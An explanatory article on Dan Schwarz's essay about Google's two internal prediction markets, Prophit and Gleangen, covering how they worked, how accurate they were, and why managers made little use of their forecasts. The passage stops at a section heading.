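# Dan Schwarz's essay on the death and life of prediction markets at Google

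## What does the essay describe, and how did Google's two markets work?

"The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google" is a 2024 essay in Asterisk Magazine by the software engineer Dan Schwarz. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the prices serve as forecasts. Google has run two corporate prediction markets, meaning markets for its own employees. Prophit opened in April 2005 and eventually closed. Schwarz created the second, Gleangen, which opened in 2020. The essay's subtitle, listed in Gwern's *‘Google’ directory*, is about why Prophit failed and whether Gleangen will endure. Schwarz's main conclusion is that getting employees to forecast was easier than getting managers to use the forecasts.

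Schwarz worked at Google from 2014 to 2022, according to the biography accompanying Collier's interview with him in *Behind the scenes*. He then became chief technology officer of Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts without any betting, and he now heads FutureSearch, a company he co-founded to build AI forecasters. His account of Gleangen is therefore first-hand, but Prophit's early years came well before he joined Google. He has spent his career since Google selling forecasts, so he has good reason to know the difficulties and some reason to care what the essay concludes.

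*The death and life of prediction markets at Google* has a few slips, though they don't affect its history of the markets. Schwarz wrote that Google "pioneered" on-site cafés, A/B tests (showing different users different versions of a product and comparing the results) and "dogfooding" (releasing a product to one's own staff first). Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected that people at Microsoft were already talking about dogfooding in 1988, a decade before Google existed. Schwarz, posting as ddp26, agreed that he had overstated the point and said "popularized" would have been better, though at least one reader disputed that too.

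Both systems build on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people better than a central planner can. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to judge whether policies would deliver what their backers promised. As Schwarz recounts in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), a group of scholars including Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman argued in 2007 that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". A large company seems a natural place to try them, because the engineer who knows that a launch will slip may work several levels below the person who announces the launch date.

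### How a price becomes a forecast

A contract might pay 1 token if a product ships by the end of March, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 0.30, an employee who puts the chance of shipping at 50% should buy it. She gains 0.70 if the product ships and loses 0.30 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain 0.20 on average. A colleague who puts the chance at 10% should sell. He collects 0.30 now and owes 1 token if the product ships, which he expects to average 0.10, so his expected gain is also 0.20. Only someone who puts the chance at 30% has no reason to trade.

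Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. The price settles when nobody with tokens to spare thinks it wrong enough to trade on, and people take that price as the forecast. Google's engineers designed Prophit's prices to be read this way. In a 2005 blog post, which the Institute for the Future quoted in *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well*, Bo Cowgill of Google wrote that a price should "in theory, reflect a consensus probability that the event will occur". Events priced at 10 cents should therefore happen about 10 percent of the time.

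In practice, traders have limited budgets and most dislike risk, so the price need not equal their average belief. One reader in mfro's thread cited a calculation for an idealised market of rational traders with equal budgets, in which a price of 50% could go with an average belief anywhere between 29% and 71%. Schwarz replied to this kind of worry with an empirical test, which is to sort past questions by price and check whether the events happened as often as the prices implied. If they did, it is reasonable to treat prices as probabilities, whatever the traders believed.

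Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, list thin trading, weak incentives, limited entry and traders with ulterior motives as problems for a company's internal market. On a public exchange, an outsider who notices a wrong price can profit by correcting it. Outsiders can't trade on a company's internal market, and the employees who can may work on the project in question. Much of the design of Prophit and Gleangen makes sense as an attempt to get enough people to trade honestly without letting anyone lose real money.

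### Prophit

Google employees Bo Cowgill, Doug Banks, Patri Friedman, Ilya Kirnos and Piaw Na set up Prophit with help from Hal Varian, who later became Google's chief economist. Employees traded in Goobles, a play currency whose name puns on roubles. They got Goobles free, so they could win prizes but couldn't lose their own money. The Dartmouth's *Google employees place bets, Zitzewitz analyzes data* (2008) reported that traders could exchange Goobles for small prizes and that Google put up $10,000 in prizes each quarter. The newspaper also put the number of participants at 1,463, so the prizes would have averaged about $7 per person per quarter.

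Many of the questions concerned Google's own business, such as how many users Gmail would have by a given date, whether the company would open an office in Russia, or when a product would launch. Others concerned outside events that mattered to Google. There were also "fun" markets on film ratings, petrol prices and sport. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that Prophit was full of entertaining markets to encourage people to use it, and that he did the same with Gleangen. People who joined to trade on the World Series might then also trade on a launch date.

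The essay makes another error in one of the outside questions, which Schwarz gives as "Will Apple launch a computer based on Intel's Power PC chip?" A reader on Hacker News pointed out that Intel didn't make that chip and that Apple had been selling computers with PowerPC processors since 1994. The reader guessed that Schwarz meant Intel's x86 chips. That is almost certainly right, because The Dartmouth gives the question as whether Apple would release an Intel-based Mac. This was a sensible question in 2005, and the error seems to have come from retelling it.

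Prophit was large for its time. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, described it as the largest corporate experiment with prediction markets they knew of. According to Google's 2005 post, more than a thousand employees had bid on 146 events in 43 subject areas. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*, about 1,500 employees had made some 80,000 trades after two and a half years, or about 53 each. These figures suggest that most of the people who would ever trade on Prophit joined in its first months, and that growth was slow after that even though Google was hiring fast.

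Their study also used Prophit to examine how information spreads within a firm. The researchers could compare records of who bet on what, and when, with records of who sat where. Google (2008) reported that people in the same location tended to make the same trades at the same time. The best predictor of a person's trades was what people at nearby desks were doing, and the correlation appeared soon after people moved next to each other.

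Google also planned to take Prophit outside the company, but legal and political complications around online gambling in the United States blocked a public launch, according to a machine-written summary of the essay. This is thin evidence. The summary appears in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography under the entry Schwartz (2024), *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (the bibliography misspells Schwarz's name). The explanation is plausible, since a website where the public bet on events would have immediately faced the question of whether it was gambling. That question hardly arose inside Google because nobody there staked anything.

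Prophit's end date is less certain than its start date. In December 2021, Google employees Schwarz and Taylor (2021) wrote in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* that the company had run its first market from 2005 to 2007. According to the bibliography's summary, Google abandoned the project in 2011. The later date is more likely. The Dartmouth still described the market in the present tense in January 2008, and a former employee, commenting at Astral Codex Ten below a December 2021 post about Gleangen, recalled using Prophit when he worked at Google "a decade ago", which suggests about 2011. The researchers studied two and a half years of the market, from April 2005 to roughly the autumn of 2007, so "2005 to 2007" may be the span of the published data. The former employee also remembered the reward as "play money with leaderboards" and thought it was not quite the right incentive.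 The cash for prizes may have run out by then, or he may never have won one.

The blogger Scott Alexander spoke to Google employees for Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. His explanation for the market's closure was that its founders left and nobody who remained really knew what to do with it.

### Gleangen

Gleangen began in 2020, when the pandemic raised questions on which there was little past data and a group of Google employees decided to try a prediction market again. Schwarz and Taylor name two advantages they had over the 2005 team. Google now employed many more people who could take part, and a small team could build the platform in less than a year using the company's own cloud services.

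That second advantage explains why a fairly full public account of Gleangen's rules exists. The account is a sales document that Schwarz and Taylor wrote for Google Cloud's blog. Taylor managed customer accounts at Google Cloud, and the post ends by inviting other firms to get in touch about building a similar platform. There is little reason to doubt its description of how the trading worked, but its praise of the results calls for more caution.

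Any employee could write a question, which was unusual among prediction markets at the time. Alexander observed that this usually goes badly because most people are terrible at writing questions with an objective answer. Google therefore had a dedicated team of moderators review each question and amend it where necessary. They checked its resolution criteria, the rules set in advance for deciding how the question came out. A Metaculus user in mfro's thread described a question whose criteria went wrong. It asked whether a certain country would block YouTube before 2025. The country slowed the site until it was useless in practice but never technically blocked it, so forecasters who understood the politics could still lose because of the question's wording.

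The questions included ones about COVID-19, engineering milestones and technology trends. One asked whether Google would build large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into Gmail by spring 2023. Alexander asked what people did with the answers and heard that the most popular use was personal, to find out when they would have to come back to the office. The Googlers he spoke to saw no sign that executives paid much attention to the answers.

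Accounts of the rewards differ. Alexander reported that Gleangen paid out in play money and a place on a leaderboard. Schwarz wrote in the essay that he also got approval for "valuable prizes", as Prophit had done, and he told Hacker News readers that some traders won things like iPads. He ran the system, so his version should carry more weight, though the prizes may have started after Alexander's informants spoke. Some readers of the essay thought employees were betting real money, and one was astonished that Google's lawyers had allowed it, but Schwarz confirmed in the thread that traders had no money at risk. The prizes probably didn't matter much to most traders. A commenter who wrote as though he had seen the market from inside compared it to Memegen, Google's internal site for jokes, where the reward for being good is that colleagues know you are good. He said that a few handfuls of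 people were really into the market and the great majority dabbled.

By December 2021 Gleangen had collected over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees, an average of at most about 17 each, compared with 53 trades per person on Prophit. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a Gleangen prediction became a trade only if somebody took the other side. Still, they fit the commenter's description of a market with a wide following and a small core.

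### From a forecast to a trade

Gleangen's designers didn't require employees to place orders on an exchange, which most people have never done. An employee saw a question and the current consensus. She could click once to say the figure should be higher or lower, or enter her own forecast as a range, with a degree of confidence on each side of it. The software turned her input into orders. According to Schwarz and Taylor, the probabilities became prices and the confidence became volume, the number of contracts on offer.

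In an invented example, people trade contracts that will each be worth 1 token if an office reopens by 1 September. The highest bid, the most anyone currently offers for a contract, is 0.40 tokens. The lowest ask, the least anyone will accept for one, is 0.48 tokens. Ben is offering six contracts at that price.

Ana thinks the chance is between 55% and 65%, and she is more confident about the lower figure. The software might translate her forecast into a bid for ten contracts at up to 0.55 and an ask for five contracts at 0.65. Her bid is above Ben's ask of 0.48, which is the best price available, so the matching program pairs them and she buys his six contracts at 0.48. Her bid for the other four stays open at 0.55. If the next lowest ask is 0.60, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is now 0.55 to 0.60, instead of 0.40 to 0.48.

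Gleangen displayed that gap, the bid-ask spread, as the consensus. Nobody will pay more than 0.55 or sell for less than 0.60. When the date arrives, Ana and Ben settle. If the office has reopened, Ana gains 0.52 tokens on each of her six contracts, for a total of 3.12, and Ben loses the same amount. If it hasn't, she loses 2.88 tokens to him. Either way, both learn something about their own judgement.

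In the same system, prices could also be dates, as for "When will interest rates rise?", or numbers, as for a question about the level of the rate. Because orders stayed open, the consensus could change at any time. Schwarz and Taylor show the history of one COVID-19 question whose probability swung between about 10% and 90% over nine months.

Good forecasters start with no extra influence in this scheme but gain it as they succeed. Gleangen let people with a good record state their predictions with more confidence, which meant larger orders and more effect on the consensus. Schwarz and Taylor found that over time people drifted towards the topics they were good at. This process is supposed to identify the experts among employees without anyone having to name them.

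Drawing on the same experience, they advise other firms to make it easy to enter a precise forecast, reward people who know something, keep questions open so that the consensus can follow the news, and tell forecasters how they did. They suggest asking about the next quarter before the next year, because people improve only once they learn the outcomes. They also suggest combining the market with machine learning, either by feeding its forecasts into a larger statistical model or by letting software trade as a market maker, which always quotes both a buying and a selling price so that an employee can trade even when no one else is trading.

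Gleangen continued after its creator, Schwarz, left Google in 2022. His essay says that as of August 2024, a team was still refining the market to make it useful to senior management. Writing in Asterisk in 2026, he called it Google's current internal prediction market.

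## Were the markets' forecasts any good?

Prophit's forecasts were good overall. Events happened roughly as often as its prices implied, and its forecasts of demand for Google's products were more accurate than those of the managers responsible for those products. It did worst at predicting whether Google would finish its projects on time, which senior managers presumably most wanted to know. There is much less evidence on Gleangen, and it comes mainly from one chart that Google itself published.

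### How well Prophit's prices matched events

Cowgill and colleagues analysed 70,706 trades made on 270 questions between April 2005 and September 2007. One employee wrote a trading program that took part in about half of them. Each question had two to five possible answers, each with its own contract. The researchers ran the test that Schwarz recommends, sorting the trades into 20 groups by price (0–5%, 5–10% and so on).

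Prophit's forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the markets predicted. Expensive contracts paid out slightly less often than their prices implied and cheap ones slightly more often, so traders as a group were slightly overconfident.

The results were worse when the researchers separated outcomes that were good for Google from bad ones, which they could do for 157 questions. On questions with two answers, such as whether a project would meet its deadline, the better outcome for Google traded at 46% on average but happened 20% of the time. Across all 157 questions, traders overpriced the best outcomes for Google by about 10 percentage points, a pattern called optimism bias.

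A calibration chart can easily hide a bias like this. If traders overprice "on time", they must underprice "late" by about as much, and when both contracts trade near 50%, the two errors largely cancel out. Together, the contracts on these two-answer questions traded at 51% and paid out 49% of the time, so they look almost perfectly calibrated.

On questions with five answers, such as ranges for the number of Gmail users, traders overpriced the middle range but showed little optimism. They priced the middle range at 30%, and it came up 18% of the time. They priced the worst range for Google at 16%, and it came up 24% of the time. The second gap could be chance, but traders generally underpriced extreme outcomes.

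### Where the optimism came from

The optimism bias came entirely from questions whose outcomes Google employees could influence, such as office openings and project deadlines. Traders showed no clear optimism about demand for Google's products, and they were too pessimistic about outside news.

One possible explanation is that employees bet on their own projects to impress management. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could check this because they knew who worked on what. Project members and their friends made about 10% of trades and tended to bet optimistically, though the pattern was statistically clear only for the friends. Other experienced engineers at headquarters tended to bet against them, which pushed prices back towards the right level.

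Some of the optimism seems to have come from employees' mood rather than a deliberate attempt to make their projects look good. The day after Google's shares rose by 2%, the bias was about 4 points larger than usual, and the effect disappeared within a day or so. It's hard to see why a rise in the share price would give anyone a new reason to flatter their own project for one day. New hires were also more optimistic than other employees. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they mistook the company's targets for forecasts. Google officially advised teams to set targets they would meet only 65% of the time.

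Google might also have had a run of bad luck that no sensible trader would have expected. Cowgill and colleagues doubt this, because Google's share price more than tripled during the study and most of the rise came in 2005, when the bias was largest. I find this only partly convincing, since a company's share price can rise sharply even when its products launch late.

The bias was about 21 points in 2005, 3 in 2006 and 9 in 2007, and the last two figures are small enough to be chance. Cowgill and Zitzewitz say the market improved because traders with more experience were better at spotting wrong prices, and traders who did badly were more likely to stop. Both take time, so a company that tries a market for one quarter will probably see it at its worst.

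### Neighbours who traded alike

The researchers also found that an employee was 12–20% more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague ten feet away had done so. Trades by people on different floors of the same building were no more alike than trades by people in different cities. Friendship didn't predict similar trades, but working relationships did to some extent, as did sharing a native language other than English.

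Sitting near each other seems to have made employees trade alike. Cowgill and colleagues could distinguish this from the possibility that Google seated like-minded people together, because its American employees changed desks about every 90 days. An employee's trades resembled those of current and recent neighbours, but not those of people who would become neighbours three months later.

This matters for accuracy because a crowd's mistakes cancel out best when people make them independently. If ten people trade on one rumour from the next desk, the market gains one piece of information, not ten. But talking to neighbours also spreads accurate news. The researchers measured who agreed with whom and didn't test whether the agreement made prices more or less accurate. Robin Hanson, in a comment reproduced by the blog Midas Oracle, thought the work was important for organisational sociology but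 little help in finding markets valuable to a firm.

### Markets against experts

A biased market can still give the best forecast available, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared market forecasts at three companies with forecasts by the companies' own experts. They named the third company as Koch Industries in their 2013 draft but called it "Firm X" in the published paper.

Only Ford had formal expert forecasts, which covered weekly sales of six vehicle models. The researchers compared each expert forecast with the market's forecast from just before the expert's was issued. At Google, they inferred the expert forecasts from the ranges of possible results in each question. The organisers had asked the relevant product manager, for example Gmail's, to choose ranges that were equally likely. Koch's experts had done the same for economic statistics, or had picked a single figure that the result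 was equally likely to fall above or below. For Google and Koch, the researchers used market prices from the first day of trading, so that the market didn't benefit from later news.

They scored the forecasts by mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. The market had the lower error in all four comparisons:

| Company | What the experts forecast | Market's error compared with experts' | p-value |
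|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly vehicle sales | 26% lower | 0.104 |
| Google | Demand for products | 27% lower | 0.00004 |
| Koch | Economic statistics, in ranges | 8% lower | 0.002 |
| Koch | Economic statistics, above or below a figure | 9% lower | 0.002 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the market and the experts were really equally accurate.

The paper's headline figure is that the markets' squared error was up to 25% lower than the experts'. For example, an expert's error on yes-or-no questions might be 0.20 and the market's 0.15. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster who always says either 72% or 28% scores about 0.20, and one who always says either 82% or 18% scores about 0.15. The improvement in this example is therefore like being able to say 82%, with good calibration, where the expert could only say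 72%.

For quantities such as car sales, cutting the squared error by 25% reduces the typical miss by only about 13%, because squaring exaggerates differences. If Ford's expert was typically wrong by 1,000 vehicles, the market would be wrong by about 870. That improvement could still be useful to a company that plans its factories around these numbers.

Ford's test is the fairest, since its experts were doing their normal job and hardly any traders could see their forecasts. Its result is also the least certain, because it rests on 78 forecasts over 13 weeks, and a gap that large would appear by luck alone about one time in ten. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes the same p-value of 0.104 from the published paper. The draft's analysis also gave Ford's expert some weight alongside the market, which suggests Ford would have done best by combining the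 two.

Google's result is far more certain statistically, but its market was compared with forecasts that were easier to beat. The product managers may have spent only a few minutes on their ranges. Traders could see those ranges before they bet, so they only had to improve on an expert's opinion.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz keep the figure of 25% in the published abstract, but they mention optimism bias only at Google. The draft's abstract reported it at Ford too. In one Ford market described in the draft, employees bet on whether focus groups would like possible new car features, and they greatly overpriced the features that had only lukewarm support. The researchers had just 15 days of data from that market, so it may have improved later. Koch's market, where 57 hand-picked employees made an average of 220 trades each, showed almost no bias from the start.

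Cowgill helped create Prophit and worked at Google until 2009, and Zitzewitz was a visiting scientist there in 2008. These ties to Google worry me less because the researchers reported plenty of unflattering results.

A bigger gap is that they didn't compare the markets with a simple statistical model. In *Prediction without markets* (2010), Goel and colleagues did this for thousands of sports events and for film box-office results, and found that markets were only slightly better than polls and simple models. In American football and baseball, models with two or three parameters nearly matched the market. A simple model could also do nearly as well as the market on Gmail's user numbers, which have a history to extrapolate from, but this is less likely for a one-off event such as opening an office in Russia.

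### Gleangen's calibration chart

There is no comparable study of Gleangen, but Schwarz and Taylor published a calibration chart of its first 200 probability questions. They took the consensus on each question six months, three months, two months, one month and one week before the answer was known, and ran the same test with ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). They judged the market "fairly accurate".

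Writing on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander said he couldn't tell whether the chart showed overconfidence or underconfidence, because the axes had no labels. He could see that the line deviated from perfect calibration, and said that in a real-money market he would have expected someone to profit from the error until it disappeared.

Some of that departure may be noise. Two hundred questions spread over ten bands average 20 per band. If 20 independent events each have a 70% chance, the share that happen will often be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Using five dates per question adds points to the chart but not much information, because all five forecasts share the same outcome. The caption also describes a single line for the consensus, so the chart doesn't show whether forecasts made six months ahead were any good, though these would usually be more useful to a planner than forecasts made a week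 ahead.

Even a perfect calibration chart wouldn't show that the forecasts were informative. If 30% of projects finish on time, a market that prices every project at 30% is perfectly calibrated, but its prices don't help anyone identify which projects are in trouble. Prophit's product managers came fairly close to this kind of calibration. On the five-answer questions that mattered to Google, they meant the ranges to be equally likely, and each came up between 18% and 27% of the time. The market still beat the managers on questions about demand, because its prices favoured different ranges on different questions.

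Google also chose what to publish, in a post meant to attract customers. I take the chart as weak evidence that Gleangen's prices weren't wildly wrong. It doesn't separate good news for Google from bad, so it can't rule out the kind of optimism that was hidden in Prophit's overall figures.

### Whether a price is a probability

Some critics think it's a mistake to read prices as probabilities at all. In the calculation raised on Hacker News, a price of 50% could be consistent with a wide range of average beliefs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) started the debate among economists over this problem.

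Manski assumes that traders don't mind risk, so each bets their whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. Suppose 100 traders have 1 token each. A contract that pays 1 token if an event happens costs 0.75, and the opposite contract costs 0.25. If 75 traders think the chance is above 75%, they buy 100 of the first contract between them, and the other 25 buy 100 of the second. The two sides balance, so the price stays at 0.75.

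The price therefore depends on how many traders think the chance is above 75%, not on how far above. If the 75 buyers think it's barely above 75% and everyone else thinks the event is impossible, the average belief is about 56%. If the buyers are certain it will happen and everyone else puts the chance just below 75%, the average is about 94%. In general, for a price *p*, the average belief can be anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At a price of 50%, the range is 25% to 75%.

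Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that prices are usually close to the average belief under a broad range of more realistic assumptions. People who dislike risk bet more when they think the price is further off, rather than betting everything on a tiny disagreement, so the strength of their opinions affects the price too.

*When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (Mantovani and Filippin, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants received private clues about which of two states was true. Prices came closer to the average belief when people traded continuously, as they did on Prophit, than when everyone submitted orders at once for a single price. Participants' attitudes to risk made no significant difference. Trading moved their beliefs towards the market price rather than the truth, so traders' agreement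 with a price isn't good evidence that it's right.

Schwarz replied in mfro's thread that calibration is what counts, which sidesteps this debate. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) had answered Manski in much the same way, arguing that what matters is whether the price predicts the event and whether any other method predicts it better. I think this is right for a manager, who wants to know whether the product will ship and has little use for the traders' average opinion.

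But the test has to use the same kind of question the manager is asking. Prophit passed it overall but failed it on deadlines, where a price of 46% corresponded to a real chance closer to 20%. This bias would also have been difficult to correct for, because it had mostly gone by 2006. A manager who had learned in 2005 to discount optimistic forecasts would soon have been discounting them too much.

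## Why did managers make so little use of the forecasts?

Schwarz argues that forecasts of a company's own progress are hard to act on. In a passage of the essay that he quotes in mfro's thread, he writes that acting on them requires "solving complex operational problems and understanding the moral mazes that managers face". *Moral Mazes* is the title of a 1988 book by the sociologist Robert Jackall about how managers get ahead in large companies. Suppose a market puts the chance of an on-time launch at 20%. The project is in trouble, but the price doesn't show why. A director who wants to fix it has to find the cause, and then perhaps take engineers from another team or tell her own boss that the launch date was never realistic.

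This explanation covers several possible causes. Managers may have no use for the forecasts, or they may dislike what the forecasts imply about them. The employees who know the truth may also have too little reason to trade on it. The remedies for these causes conflict. A company can make forecasts more useful by asking about the projects its managers worry about most, but those forecasts are also the most likely to embarrass someone.

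### Two forecasts that managers acted on

Google employees told Astral Codex Ten that they saw no sign of executives using Gleangen much. They may not have been in a position to know, since an executive could look at a price before a meeting without anyone noticing. But Schwarz gives a similar account, and he had good reason to advertise any successes.

There are two known exceptions, both from Prophit. In the first, filling a senior executive post had been a quarterly goal for Google's leaders for six quarters. Prophit's traders thought the leaders were very unlikely to fill it on time. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive drew laughter by claiming to be "shocked and outraged" that employees weren't doing more "brown-nosing". The leaders then "made some hard decisions" and completed the hire on time.

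The executives knew better than anyone how long the goal had been on the list, and that was enough to give it poor odds. They probably learned little about the hire itself from the price, but they could see from it that the rest of the company had noticed the delay. Schwarz credits the market with nudging them, though after six quarters they might have made the same decisions anyway.

In the second case, a manager seems to have learned something new from the forecast. Cowgill told a conference in 2008 that Prophit's traders had predicted a project was running late, and that a manager looked into it and found "some glitches". ITBusiness.ca, which reported the talk, didn't name the project or say whether it recovered. Cowgill was also promoting a market he had helped create. Two cases are few for a market with at least 270 questions, although other managers may have acted on a price without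 mentioning it.

### Forecasts that managers didn't need

For a fuller critique, Schwarz refers readers to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report that the forecasters Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) wrote for Upstart, a company that uses AI in lending. They point out that a better forecast is useful only if it changes a decision. A sales forecast matters a great deal to a factory that makes goods to order, but it may not help a sales team sell more. Similarly, a forecast may not help a team that is behind schedule if the team is already doing everything it can to catch up.

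Some of Gleangen's questions had this problem. Schwarz writes that he asked how many parameters Google's next LaMDA language model would have, when executives would rather have known about OpenAI's next GPT model. Executives could ask the people building LaMDA about it. Employees who consulted Gleangen about the return to the office, however, needed the date to make plans and had no better source for it.

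Yagudin and colleagues suggest that a prediction market might improve a company's decisions by 20% and still be dropped after a trial because nobody could see the difference. The costs are easier to see. If 20 employees who earn between $50 and $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the company spends between $1,000 and $40,000 on their time. They roughly estimate that Google's market cost $1.5 million in wages, but their range of $50,000 to $15 million leaves the actual figure very uncertain.

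Nobody has published a comparable figure for the benefits. When the Prophit study came out in 2008, Robin Hanson asked what value Google was getting from its markets, apart from looking cool. The researchers had measured biases and the spread of information, which doesn't answer his question. The later finding that traders beat product managers at forecasting demand would show a benefit only if somebody at Google planned differently as a result.

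### Forecasts that managers didn't want

Middle managers have the most to lose from an internal market, Strumpf (2009) argues in the introduction to a special issue of *The Journal of Prediction Markets*. Companies rely on them to decide what information reaches busy executives. Managers can leave out whatever reflects badly on them, and their staff have little reason to contradict them. A market lets executives see what staff think without going through the managers.

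Microsoft's experience fits this account. Todd Proebsting, who ran markets there, told a conference in 2005 that one had predicted a product's shipping date much better than the product's manager had. According to a blogger's notes, *Prediction Markets Summit* (2005), he met resistance from middle managers but not from upper management.

Hanson thinks companies encourage managers to be overconfident about dates. In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (2007), he called Microsoft's scheduling forecasts a "big win, yet low interest" and argued that bosses favour software managers who promise early dates because they take the promise as a sign of ability. An honest manager then looks worse than an overconfident one, at least until the deadline. In *New-Hire Prediction Markets*, he adds that deadline markets take away project managers' favourite excuses. If a launch has traded for months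 at a 20% chance of being on time, its manager can't easily claim that nobody saw the delay coming. *Heads In The Sand* quotes a Boston Globe article that attributes to him the broader view that many managers and officials avoid accurate forecasts because they don't want to be accountable for what follows.

Adam Siegel, whose company Inkling sold prediction-market software, lists "scared senior management" among the three main reasons that trials fail, along with poor questions and too few traders. Blaming fearful managers is a convenient way for a vendor to explain a lost sale, but one of his paying customers also described resistance from managers. The customer, a global consumer-products company, said it had spent about a year overcoming that resistance and inertia. It then had to learn to ask questions whose answers were useful to them.

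Managers can also have good reasons to dislike these forecasts. Rhode, an economist commenting on Siegel's article, wondered why a company would set an artificial deadline and then open a market on whether the team would meet it. A demanding deadline can keep people working hard even if they will probably miss it. Google's targets were deliberately ambitious, and a team that sees its target trading at 20% may stop trying. In *Why don’t more businesses use prediction markets?* (2006), Tyler Cowen raised a related worry about morale, noting that markets turn many bettors into "losers" and make it obvious how badly most managers predict the future.

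### Employees with little to gain

Prophit's most successful traders could win $1,000 at the end of a quarter, but most traders could expect very little. Cowgill argued that anonymity made up for this. Traders didn't know who the others were, so nobody had "any incentive to kiss up". But they weren't anonymous to Google, since the researchers who studied Prophit could match trades to desks and projects. An engineer who wanted to bet against her boss's project had to trust that nobody at Google would look up her trades.

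Yagudin and colleagues doubt that small prizes will get employees to reveal what they know. They think a prize won't solve the problem at a company where someone knows the truth but has no credible way to tell management. They accept, though, that betting anonymously is less risky than speaking up.

Prophit's traders produced useful forecasts of demand despite the small prizes, so weak incentives can't explain why managers ignored those forecasts. Weak incentives may better explain why managers ignored forecasts about deadlines. The people who know most about a late project are usually working on it, and they have the most to lose if anyone finds out they bet against it. Prophit's prices were also least accurate on deadlines, although optimism among traders would produce the same result.

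### When a warning changes the outcome

A reader in mfro's thread argued that the hiring case shows a prediction market failing. Traders bet that Google's leaders would keep delaying. The leaders saw the price and acted, so the traders who had understood the situation lost their bets. Another reader expected informed traders to learn from this and avoid any question where managers could act on the price, leaving a few poorly informed people to set the prices on those questions. A third thought traders would allow for the chance of a response.

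Allowing for it creates a different problem. Suppose a hire has a 10% chance of happening on time if the executives do nothing and a 90% chance if they act. Traders think the executives are 50% likely to act, so they put the overall chance at

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%.

The 50% forecast is correct, but an executive can't tell from it that the hire is nearly hopeless without her intervention, because a hire with a 50% chance regardless of what anyone did would trade at the same price.

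The problem gets worse if the executives' response depends on the price. Suppose they act whenever the price is below 30% and otherwise do nothing. No price is then correct, because the real chance is 90% whenever the price is below 30% and 10% whenever it is higher. If a low price only makes them more likely to act, traders may be able to find a correct one. For example, if the chance of action is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the price, the chance of success is 0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), or 0.9 − 0.8*p*, which equals *p* only when *p* is 50%.

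The readers are right that a forecast can't always be both a clear warning and an accurate prediction. But Google's executives wanted to fill the post, so a low price that proved wrong was more useful to them than one they ignored. This also complicates the accuracy studies, because a successful warning appears as an error on a calibration chart.

There is little sign that low prices on Prophit often led managers to rescue projects. If they had, more projects would have finished on time than the prices implied, but far fewer did. Some traders may have expected managers to step in and lost their bets when they didn't.

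### Asking what would happen if managers acted

A conditional forecast would keep the warning visible. Google could have opened two markets on whether the hire would happen on time, one for if the executives changed their plan and one for if they didn't. In the example, the prices would be 90% and 10% respectively. Once the executives had decided, the organisers would cancel all trades in the market whose condition wasn't met. If the executives changed their plan, traders who had bet that the old plan would fail would get their tokens back instead of losing them.

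Hanson has long recommended tying forecasts to decisions. In *New-Hire Prediction Markets* he argues that firms should ask how the chance of meeting a deadline would change if they altered the project's resources, requirements or management. In 2014 he told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that decision-makers don't always know how to act on ordinary forecasts, and that forecasts tied to a decision would be more obviously useful.

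Traders gain nothing from cancelled trades. If a trader would gain 0.20 tokens on average when the condition is met, and the condition is 50% likely, the trade is worth only 0.10 tokens. If the condition is 5% likely, it is worth 0.01. Prices will therefore tend to be least reliable for the options that managers rarely choose, even if those are the ones they most need advice about. Two markets also need more traders than one, and somebody has to define the action in advance, in more precise terms than "made some hard decisions".

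Conditional prices can also be misleading. Suppose executives hire only when they have a strong candidate. With a strong candidate, the chance of success is 90% if they hire and 85% if they don't. Without one, it is 10% either way. The two conditional prices would be 90% and 10%, so hiring would appear to add 80 percentage points when it really adds at most 5. Zitzewitz discussed the difficulty of inferring causes from market prices at the same 2005 conference as Proebsting. A company could avoid this problem by deciding at random whether to hire, but few executives would agree to that.

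Conditional forecasts would not make the politics any easier either. A pair of markets on whether a project will finish on time, one if its manager stays and one if she leaves, is more useful than a single price but much harder for her to accept.

### Could employees rig the outcome?

Employees can influence many of the events they bet on. Strumpf warns that someone could bet against a project and then sabotage it, since it is much easier to make a project fail than succeed. Schwarz replied to readers that he accepted this criticism "in theory, but not in practice". He argued that low stakes are enough to get people to take part, and that researchers who have studied corporate markets haven't found evidence of manipulation.

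Schwarz is probably right about sabotage when the stakes are as small as Google's, because few engineers would risk their jobs for an iPad. One reader doubted that even $10,000 could have affected the executive search, since it wouldn't cover a month's pay for the recruiters and interviewers involved.

Siegel had a larger sample, having run or watched thousands of markets. No client had told him of employees colluding, though he admits that collusion inside a company is extremely hard to detect. He did find manipulation in a public market on Chicago's 2007 city council elections. Supporters opened extra accounts to push up their candidates' prices, but only after the local press began paying attention to the market.

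The Chicago case suggests that people manipulate prices when the prices start to matter. Google's managers mostly ignored their market's prices, so the lack of manipulation there is weak evidence about what would happen if managers used them. A team leader whose budget depended on the price would have far more at stake than a prize.

### Questions too secret to ask

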